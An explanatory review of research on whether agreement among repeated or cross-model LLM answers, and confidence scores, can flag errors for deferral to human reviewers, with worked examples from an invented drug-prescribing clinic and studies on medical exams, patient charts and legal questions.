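When 50 samples agree on a wrong answer, each may have reached it independently, or something may have pushed the whole batch toward it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they set one batch of samples aside and used the other batches to estimate how often the model was right and which wrong answers it gave most often. They then simulated independent answers at those rates and compared how strongly the samples agreed in simulated and real batches where the majority was wrong.

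For example, suppose a model names linagliptin in 80% of the other batches' samples. Independent draws at that rate would give an agreement share of about 0.80. If the real batch reached 0.90, the model's preference for linagliptin would account for 0.80/0.90, or 89%, of the agreement.

For five open models, each sampled with one fixed prompt, the preference accounted for essentially all of the agreement on GPQA and AIME. For the GPT-4.1 models, it accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from Ding, whose students had written their own prompts. Letting the preference vary from batch to batch in the simulation was more than enough to explain the remaining agreement on AIME. Different prompts are therefore a likely explanation, although the two sets of models also differed in other ways.

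If a model's answers are independent draws from a fixed preference, resampling the same prompt only measures that preference more precisely. Changing the input can therefore expose errors that resampling repeats, and even unanimous agreement in a large batch can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Across the eight combinations of GPT-4.1 model, prompt style and test, high-agreement answers were right 42% to 83% of the time.

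### Where the preference comes from

Zhang, Tang and colleagues' method can't show why a model tends to give a particular wrong answer. Researchers have tested some possible causes far better than others.

#### Post-training

Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and then feedback on which answers are better. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Each model made 38 to 104 confident errors before post-training and 560 to 2,061 afterward, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

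Those multiples overstate the harm, because confident right answers also became more common. Huang and colleagues' counts imply that the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%, which is still a large increase for anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to release.

They also followed one version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had published the model at every stage:

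| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 63 | 4% |
| After example answers | 258 | 8% |
| After preference feedback | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors over the raw models to changes in the models' weights, but their figures suggest that the prompt plays a large role. When they removed the chat formatting, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. About half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen3 and a seventh for LLaMA.

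Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the training itself. Preference feedback widens the gap between the model's scores for better and worse answers, so they capped that gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the cap reduced them by only 2.4%, so it mattered mainly in prolonged training.

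Models do not always repeat their confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated them about 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 72%, while the right answer appeared in 7% of samples or fewer. The paper describes the 68% both as a share of errors and as a share of samples, so it is unclear how many errors never changed. Still, agreement across ten samples barely distinguished right from wrong among confident answers, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen3. Voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of LLaMA-3-8B's confident errors.

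The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy on raw models and 0.51 on assistants. The lower figure probably describes only confident answers, because Tan and colleagues' assistants scored above 0.8 on errors that varied between runs.

#### Misconceptions

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may make the same error in every run because it learned a falsehood that is common in its training text, but they didn't test this. Testing it properly would mean training otherwise identical models on text with and without a particular falsehood.

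Huang and colleagues' results suggest that misconceptions are only part of the explanation. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked sixth among the possible tokens. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, it typically ranked 42nd. Many of the PopQA errors look more like inventions that fill a gap in knowledge than like popular beliefs. Rewording the question may be less likely to recover an answer that the model ranks so low.

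#### Position habits

Researchers can test for position habits by moving the answer options. Ding shuffled them and found that position habits account for some of the agreement. Ali compared which questions 24 models got right or wrong and looked for shared patterns. Apart from overall ability, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the options. Without one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, only a weaker pattern remained. Position habits therefore cause some stable errors, but perhaps only in some models.

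#### Faulty answer keys

Some answers counted as stable errors are correct, and the answer key is wrong. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors in Huang and colleagues' study and confirmed that 493 were wrong. Tan and colleagues reviewed 300 automatic grades and disagreed with one, although that mainly tests the grader, not the key. Faulty keys therefore explain very few stable errors on short factual questions. They may explain more on difficult science questions, where Ding found some doubtful answers.

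### Asking a different model

The main way to address the ceiling is to check stable answers with another model, which may give a different answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. At that rate, Llama would repeat about 4 of the clinic's 40 stable errors and expose the other 36.

The 9.6% figure probably makes a simple check look better than it is. Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger, so it may have been able to answer many of the questions correctly. The figure also leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time, and on those questions a single answer from Llama could still match the error.

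Other studies report much more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because the 87% covers only the models that were wrong. The share of stable errors that a check misses is

chance that the checking model is also wrong × chance that it then gives the same wrong answer

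If the checking model is also wrong on 30% of the stable errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, it misses 26% of the stable errors. Two models that usually give the same answer when both are wrong can therefore still be useful checks on each other, as long as they mostly fail on different questions.

The legal test also shows that disagreement among models can be a useful flag for errors even when their majority vote does poorly. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Deferring every question on which the models disagreed would catch nearly all the errors, though it would probably also defer a great many right answers.

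A checking model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions, compared with the third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models by the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. This is a problem for a clinic that already uses one of the best models, since other strong models are the most likely to repeat its mistakes.

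A team can measure the overlap on its own cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs each of five answers from one model with each of five from another. It then divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one answer is wrong. If one model wrongly names linagliptin five times and the other names it twice and metformin three times, the result is 10/25, or 0.40. Unlike the 87%, this measure is lower when the other model is right.

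The next table applies different amounts of overlap to the clinic's 840 stable cases, assuming that the checking model also disagrees with 80 of the 800 right answers.

| Stable errors repeated by the checking model | Errors newly caught | Wrong share of new flags | Selective risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 4 | 5% | 4.8% |

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the check is worth keeping in the first two rows but not in the last.

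#### Cheaper ways to use another model

The checking model doesn't have to write its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the original answer and measured how improbable it found each token:

surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

If the checking model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer scores 2. If the probability is 0.02, it scores 50. On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the original model's token entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

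Results varied widely between model pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B as the checker, AUROC for OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU was 0.896, against 0.503 for OLMo's own entropy. On a version of TriviaQA, the same checker reached only 0.772 on Llama-3-8B's answers, while a measure of how unlikely each answer was under Llama itself reached 0.885. These baselines also measured confidence in a single answer. Gorbett and Jana note that semantic entropy and comparing two models' written answers can reach higher AUROCs but require more computation, so the method is a low-compute first check, not a proven replacement for resampling.

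Another option is to divide the same number of runs among several models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compares ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. It subtracts a model's disagreement with itself from its disagreement with the others. This difference flagged errors best when a model's own answers agreed, and on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. The method therefore suits the clinic's choice among four drugs.

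#### When the best model needs checking

In many of these experiments, the checking model was larger or more accurate than the model it checked. A clinic with access to such a model should consider using it to answer the questions instead. A weaker model would then have to catch the better model's stable errors.

Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on a checking model's internal activity as it read answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and combined its score with that of the original classifier. On stable errors in SciQ, the original classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a smaller Qwen model raised this to 0.836, a smaller Llama model to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.879. A weaker model from another family can therefore help a little, but the largest gain came from a stronger one.

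The clinic can test a candidate on its 840 stable past cases. If the candidate disagrees with 80 of the right answers, it must catch at least nine of the 40 errors to be worth the extra referrals.

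## Evidence from medicine, law and other high-stakes work

Most medical studies of unstable answers use exam questions, which have an answer key, so researchers can check whether unstable answers are wrong more often. But an exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient's record can be incomplete or contradictory. Many of the studies also report only how often answers change. A clinic can't judge from that alone whether deferring on unstable answers would send the right cases to its pharmacist.

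### Medical exam questions

Google researchers ran an early test of deferral on MedQA in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). They sampled 41 reasoned answers to each question from the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM and withheld the most common answer when too few samples agreed with it. With 45% of questions deferred, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%. Without deferral, a vote over 11 samples was 67.6% accurate on the full test, and accuracy with 41 samples was probably close to that.

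These figures imply about 324 errors per 1,000 questions without deferral. With deferral, the model would release 550 answers, of which about 96 (roughly one in six) would be wrong. The 450 deferred questions would include about 228 of the errors, or 70%, so the model would refer about two questions for each error caught. Deferring the same number at random would catch about 45% of the errors. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the far smaller Qwen3-8B made fewer errors at similar coverage in *Unanimously Wrong*.

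The same kind of rule would have failed completely on another model. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, put 200 MedQA questions to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, in five prompt styles. One kept the original wording, and the others were formal, simplified, stripped to the bare question, or written as an instruction to answer as a physician. Random decoding was off, and the model had room for only a few words, so it could not reason first. It gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 questions and was wrong on 77 of those. The accuracy of its majority answers, 40%, supplies the rest of the table:

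| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all five styles | 50 | 77 | 127 |
| Answer changed | 30 | 43 | 73 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Deferring the 73 unstable questions would have caught 43 errors, while deferring 73 at random would have caught about 44. The error rate among released answers would have been 60.6%, compared with 60% without deferral. The flag's AUROC works out to 0.49. A finer score could not have helped much, because the stable errors limit the AUROC to 0.56.

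If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the clinic should defer every question to a person, since even the stable answers were right only 39% of the time. Reordering the options, which none of the five styles did, might have exposed more of the 77 stable errors by revealing a preference for certain letters. Hariprasad suggests instead that Gemma 2 acquired confident habits from the larger model used to train it, but did not test this.

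Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but bases this on comparing the averages of five models, which can't show whether a given model is wrong more often on the questions where its answer changes. The count for Gemma 2 does address this, but only for one model on one test. The study also shows that a change can preserve a question's meaning and still make the answers less accurate. Phi-3 Mini, another small model, answered 48.0% of MedQA questions correctly when given only the question and 26.5% when told to answer as a physician. A deferral signal that included the physician prompt would send people many questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly.

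A radiation biology exam gave a more favourable result. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 the same 335 multiple-choice questions five times in late 2023. The questions were newer than the models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. GPT-4 scored between 80% and 82% each time but changed its answer on about a tenth of the questions from one attempt to the next.

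According to the published counts, GPT-4's first answer was wrong on 20 of the 30 questions where its second answer differed (67%) and on 43 of the 305 where it didn't (14%). For GPT-3.5, the figures were 51 of 80 (64%) and 76 of 255 (30%). The Llama-2 counts are unusable because some of them repeat the GPT-3.5 counts, apparently by mistake.

Part of the gap is inevitable because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so at least half of the answers in the changed pairs must be wrong. The usefulness of this signal for deferral depends on how many errors remain among the unchanged answers, and GPT-4 repeated 43 of its 63 answers. The attempts also took place over three months through the models' public websites, so a model update could have caused some of the changes.

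The next table lists the four results. It doesn't rank the models, because the tests differ in the number and kind of runs.

| Model | Runs compared | Questions deferred | Error rate without deferral | Error rate after deferral | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 41 samples | 45% | 32% | 17.5% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 | 5 prompt styles | 37% | 60% | 61% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 2 attempts | 9% | 19% | 14% | 32% |
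| GPT-3.5 | 2 attempts | 24% | 38% | 30% | 40% |

### Studies that report only how often answers change

#### Shuffled options

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, report one of the highest flip rates in medicine. They tested Google's medical model MedGemma-4B on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and reordered the answer options. The model changed its answer on 59.1% of questions on average. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% in the original order to 27.3% after a random shuffle and to 20.2% after one rotation.

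Those figures are hard to trust. An accuracy of 20.2% is worse than guessing among four options. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran four orderings and translated each letter back to its option. Average accuracy was then 45.1%, close to the original, and average agreement was 70%. A likely explanation is that the main test compared letters instead of the options behind them, at least when grading. The paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers also conflicts with its headline results, because it implies 54% accuracy for the prompt reported at 47.6%.

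The second test is therefore a better measure of how often MedGemma changes its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest using agreement across orderings to decide when the model should abstain. They don't report accuracy at different levels of agreement, so their results don't show how many errors this would catch.

#### Clinical paraphrases

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked more carefully whether their changes were harmless. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 diagnostic and exam questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three models trained to judge whether one text implies another then checked whether each version and its original implied each other, and at least two had to approve the version. Two language models and a clinician reviewed the 1,776 versions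 that passed, and 15 failed the final review.

Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, without random decoding and with the options in a fixed order. On average, 7% to 17% of paraphrases changed a model's answer. Depending on the model and question set, 15% to 37% of questions had at least one wording that turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Rephrasing the final question and switching to everyday language caused some of the most answer changes, while rewording abbreviations caused fewer. Medical training made some models more consistent and others less consistent.

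These rates are a poor basis for choosing a model. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched between right and wrong answers on the fewest questions (15%), but it was also one of the two least accurate models, with 29% right. At least 56 of its 71 wrong answers on the original wordings must therefore have stayed wrong in every paraphrase, although the model may sometimes have switched from one wrong option to another. The most accurate model, a medical version of Qwen3-8B with 72% right, switched between right and wrong on the most questions (37%).

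Alkaeed and colleagues found that compressing a model, which many developers do to save memory, can change its flip rate. Llama 3.1 8B switched between right and wrong on 12.1% of the diagnostic questions at full precision and 20.2% after compression. A clinic that plans to run a compressed model should therefore measure the signal on that version. The researchers did not test whether a flip predicts an error.

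#### Pathology images

Models that answer questions about images of tissue show similar instability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, paraphrased multiple-choice questions about pathology slides for three image models and one text-only model. Between 8% and 23% of answers changed, with no detectable change in accuracy. SlideChat, a model built for pathology, was the steadiest of the four, but it changed about a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied.

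Unchanged accuracy means about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. By the same arithmetic as in the radiation exam, at least half of the answers in the changed pairs were wrong. The study doesn't report the error rate among unchanged answers, so we can't tell how many errors a deferral rule would miss.

A further test showed that SlideChat's answers hardly depended on the image. It answered 74.8% of 1,227 questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Its underlying language model, before any pathology training, answered only 43.5% correctly without the slide. SlideChat had apparently learned which answers usually go with which questions. Paraphrasing a question doesn't disrupt these associations, so a stable answer could be one the model would give for any patient.

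To detect this problem, a team has to make changes that should alter the answer. It could pair a question with another patient's slide, or change the filtration rate in the clinic's metformin question from 24 to 90. If the model still gives the original answer, its stability under harmless changes is no reason to trust it.

### Questions where a familiar pattern misleads

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which usually makes a brain bleed plausible. But the patient has no brain, so a bleed there is impossible. Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The models tested were all from 2024 or early 2025, and the best were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini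 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%.

The researchers asked each question 15 times, shifting the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. None of the patients was an infant, so these changes should not have affected any answer. They used agreement among the runs as a confidence score. Even the best models had confidence scores higher than their accuracy, and the smaller models were more overconfident.

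A clinic therefore can't treat 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right on questions like these. Agreement might still have been generally higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but the calibration plots and Brier scores that Kim and colleagues report aren't enough to tell whether it was.

Some of the overconfidence may come from how the input was changed. Changing the age by a few days doesn't remove the mention of blood thinners, which triggers the model's habitual response. Paraphrasing or reordering the options might have produced more disagreement, though neither would remove that misleading clue.

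### Consistency and the reasons a model gives

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi reported that models with more consistent answers gave less faithful explanations, which seems to suggest that consistency is a bad sign. They asked six models 150 MedQA questions, ten times each, and measured consistency as the share of runs that gave the same answer. Separately, they had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer, deleted those concepts from the question one at a time, and asked again. They measured faithfulness as the share of deletions that changed the answer. The correlation between consistency and faithfulness was −0.466.

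This score measures whether the stated reasons affect the answer, not whether the answer is right. Right answers had lower faithfulness scores than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40). The model with the most consistent answers, MedGemma-27B, was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, OpenBioLLM-8B, was the least accurate. Consistent answers could therefore still be right more often, despite the negative correlation.

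The way the score is calculated could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose a model names metformin in 60% of runs and linagliptin in 40%. Two runs of the same question would differ 48% of the time, so deleting an irrelevant detail would often seem to change the answer. A model that names metformin every time can score above zero only if a deletion changes its answer. Its score may still be low if the question contains several clues to the same answer, because removing one leaves enough of the others.

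The study's own paraphrase test supports this concern:

| Model | Answers changed by a paraphrase | Answers changed by deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a supposedly important concept. A fairer score would subtract the changes that occur without any deletion.

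Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models, because pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. But repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14%, so the low overlap between models may mostly reflect variation in each model's wording. Their broader advice is still sensible, and a pharmacist who reviews a stable answer should check the patient's kidney function even if the model's explanation mentions it.

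### Patient scenarios and real charts

Open-ended scenarios are closer to clinical work than exam questions are, because the model has to produce a diagnosis or treatment without a list of options. In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and Gallo (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models on three sets of these scenarios. They sampled several answers to each and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The scores detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, similar to many of the results on general tests.

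Nearly every score in the study worked better for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment, which is the kind of decision the clinic's software makes. The similarity score was also poorly calibrated. Having a GPT model judge whether the answers matched gave better calibration but slightly worse ranking. The study links disagreement to error in written scenarios, but answering such questions differs from working with real health records (*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, 2024).

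A single AUROC for all of medicine may also hide differences between specialties. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared uncertainty scores across eleven clinical specialties and found that their reliability varied with specialty and question type. A hospital should therefore test its signal in each department that will use it.

There is less evidence from real patient records. Alkaeed and colleagues cite an earlier test of Llama 2 models on 2,400 real cases, in which rephrasing the instructions changed performance by 8% to 50%. Those are changes in overall performance, so they don't show whether the patients whose diagnosis changed were the ones the model got wrong.

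*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's answers about individual patient charts changed when the prompt was paraphrased. The researchers work for Century Health, a company that uses language models to extract information from patient records. In one of their tasks, the model read a clinician's instruction and answered yes or no to whether the patient's chart contained what was needed to carry it out.

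The study compared the stability of the model's answers with its certainty, measured as the gap between the probabilities of its two answers. For MedGemma-4B, the correlation was only 0.204 and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.056). The study did not compare error rates for stable and unstable answers.

A yes-or-no task makes it possible to estimate the missing error rates. If two wordings produce different answers, exactly one is wrong, so the error rate in changed pairs is 50%. If rewording doesn't affect overall accuracy, the error rate among unchanged answers is

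(e − f/2) / (1 − f)

where e is the overall error rate and f is the chance that a paraphrase changes the answer. The table applies this to two models on the chart task. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had first searched for the best prompt in two ways, either for accuracy alone or for accuracy and stability together.

| Model | Prompt chosen for | Answers changed | Overall error rate | Estimated error rate, unchanged answers | Estimated share of errors flagged |
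|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy and stability | 4.7% | 21.3% | 20% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Accuracy | 30.9% | 36.7% | 31% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Accuracy and stability | 3.6% | 47.3% | 47% | 4% |

With the prompt chosen for accuracy, Haiku's answers that changed under a paraphrase were wrong about three times as often as those that didn't, so a change would have been a useful warning. But checking one paraphrase would have caught fewer than a quarter of the errors, though more paraphrases would catch more. These are rough estimates from 50 charts.

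Searching for stable prompts made flips a weaker warning of errors. The search almost eliminated Maverick's flips, but nearly half of the model's answers were wrong. Adding stability to the search reduced flips in eight of the nine combinations of model and task and lowered accuracy in seven. Kolbeinsson and colleagues present fewer flips as an improvement, which may be true for a hospital that wants the same result from every department's prompt. A team that uses flips to decide what to defer should not select prompts this way unless it also checks how many of the stable answers are wrong.

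### Legal questions

Language models can give opposite answers to a hard legal question even when the prompt stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) uses 500 questions distilled from real cases, each with the facts, the competing arguments and a choice between two parties. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes switched parties when given the same question again, even at a temperature of zero.

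If the court's decision is the standard, one of two opposite answers must be wrong, but this doesn't show that the models made more errors on unstable questions than on stable ones. Lawyers and judges also disagree on hard cases, so a flip in the model's answer may mean the case is legally close. A lawyer would want to review such a case whichever party the model named, but a firm shouldn't count every flip as a mistake avoided.

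A small test on contracts does allow answer changes to be compared with errors. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B answered 30 questions about contracts under four request configurations, with three repeats of each. Its answers never changed between repeats, so resampling would have flagged nothing, but they changed across configurations on ten questions. Of the 20 questions where its answer stayed the same, it got 16 right and four wrong.

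The value of deferring the ten unstable questions depends on which configuration supplies the released answer:

| Configuration | Errors in 30 answers | Errors among the 10 unstable questions | Error rate before deferral | Error rate after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17% | 20% |
| B | 7 | 3 | 23% | 20% |
| C | 10 | 6 | 33% | 20% |
| D | 9 | 5 | 30% | 20% |

With configuration A, the flag would send ten questions to a lawyer and catch only one error, and the error rate among the remaining answers would rise. With configuration C, it would catch six of ten errors. Most of the flips came from the less accurate configurations, so they gave little information about the best one's answers. Thirty questions are too few to establish how well the method works on contracts, but the example shows why a team should calculate the benefit for the answer it will release.

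The Colombian law test is still the strongest legal evidence linking disagreement to error. But it compared different models, so it is better evidence for checking an answer against another model than for running the same model repeatedly.

### Whether deferral prevents harm

None of these medical and legal studies measured whether deferral prevented harm. Kolbeinsson and colleagues say they did not show that fewer flips lead to better clinical outcomes. The other studies report only flip rates, accuracy or the quality of a confidence score, and do not follow deferred cases through to the decision a person made.

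Accuracy is a poor measure of harm because it gives every error the same weight. When Sadanandan and Behzadan told MedGemma to reason step by step, it recommended allopurinol for an acute gout attack, a treatment they class as contraindicated, and named the trigeminal nerve instead of the vagus as the longest cranial nerve. Both errors lower accuracy equally, although only the first could hurt a patient.

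The benefit also depends on how accurate the reviewer is. In the invented clinic, the model got 100 of the 160 deferred cases right and 60 wrong. A pharmacist who gets 95% of the 160 right would make eight errors, so deferring would avoid 52 errors, compared with 60 for a perfect reviewer. A reviewer who gets only 62.5% right would make 60 errors, the same number as the model.

Reviewers may also find the same cases difficult. In the test by Kim and colleagues, 20 of the 100 questions were each missed by at least three of the five physicians. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of those 20 correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs. To measure how much harm the flag prevents, a study would therefore have to record the reviewer's decision and the patient's outcome, and compare them with similar cases handled without the flag.

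## Comparing disagreement with confidence scores

Measuring disagreement takes several runs per question, and it can't flag errors that the model repeats in every run. Confidence scores need only one or two calls to the model. The score can be the probability of the words in the answer, the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, or a percentage the model gives when asked how confident it is. A team should check whether one of these scores works as well as disagreement, or improves results when combined with it.

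### How to obtain each score

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. If the provider reveals these probabilities, the software can look up how likely the model was to give the answer it chose. For multiple-choice questions, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) takes the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the answer and rescales them to add up to 1.

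Scoring confidence in an answer of several tokens requires a rule for combining their probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on length. But the geometric mean can overstate confidence. Suppose a model gives the first token of "linagliptin" a probability of 0.5 and the two that finish the word nearly 1. The geometric mean is about 0.79, although the model gave the whole word a probability of only about 0.5.

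The text before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the prompt in which they read the token probabilities. The average AUROC was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The models' stated percentages scored 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined whether token probabilities did better or worse than stated percentages. The software should read the probabilities from the call that produced the answer.

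The second score requires another call to the model. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". *NoisyCoconut* (2026) describes this method as P(True). If token probabilities aren't available, the software can ask the model to judge the answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, and count that as 1, 0 or 0.5.

Any model that returns text can state its confidence as a percentage, either alongside its answer or in a second call. Asking about the model's own answer is better, because Kim and Kang found that percentages for answers supplied from elsewhere barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

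| Score | Access needed | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Probability that the answer is true | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Stated percentage | Text only | 1 or 2 |
| Disagreement | Text only | At least 2, often 5 to 10 |

Access to token probabilities can determine which method a team is able to use. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) excluded the Claude and Gemini models because their providers didn't reveal token probabilities in 2024. That may have changed, so a team would need to check what its provider offers now.

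### Ranking cases and giving truthful percentages

A deferral rule requires a score that is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A doctor who sees "90% confident" on a screen needs about 90% of the answers with that label to be right. At the invented clinic, the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so software that displayed "90%" beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated overall. It would also be useless for deferral, with an AUROC of 0.5, because right and wrong answers would get the same score.

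The usual measure of calibration error groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) includes a case where one model's badly calibrated percentages ranked answers slightly better than another model's well-calibrated ones. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B answered only 26% correctly and its stated percentages were off by 64 points on average, but their AUROC was 0.73. On CoQA, where questions about a passage form a conversation, GPT-5-mini's percentages were off by only one point and had an AUROC of 0.68.

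### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration replaces each raw confidence score with the share of past cases with that score that the model answered correctly. The table shows the result for the clinic's 1,000 cases, using an invented split of the 160 unstable ones.

| Runs that agree | Raw agreement share | Cases | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 840 | 800 | 95% |
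| 7 of 8 | 88% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 5 or 6 of 8 | 63% or 75% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 4 or fewer | 50% or less | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The new percentages are more accurate, but the four groups are in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it is 0.76 with either set of labels. The 40 stable errors are in the same group as 800 right answers, so both moved from 100% to 95%, and no relabelling of the groups can separate them.

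Small groups make the new percentages unreliable. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 examples per dataset for tuning, including the conversion of raw scores into confidences. With 50 of the clinic's cases, the bottom group would contain one or two patients. A smooth curve needs less data:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

Here s is the raw score, and the team fits a and b to the labelled cases. If b is positive, the curve always rises, so it also preserves the order.

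Fitting a separate curve for each department is an exception. If an agreement share of 7 in 8 means 90% accuracy in dermatology and 60% in preventive medicine, separate curves will rank dermatology cases with that share above preventive medicine cases with the same share. This can improve the overall ranking because the department is new information, but the order within each department stays the same.

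Retraining the model can also change the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests CalibSFT, a form of fine-tuning for confidence. On questions like those in the training data, it raised the AUROC of a score based on token probabilities from 0.836 to 0.877. For a score that averages the stated percentages behind the majority answer, it cut calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 30.5 points to 18.2, which is still slightly higher than the model's error on familiar questions without CalibSFT (17.6).

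### A comparison of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 benchmark compares 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA had open-ended answers, and TruthfulQA was in multiple-choice form. Methods that resample drew five answers per question at a temperature of 1.

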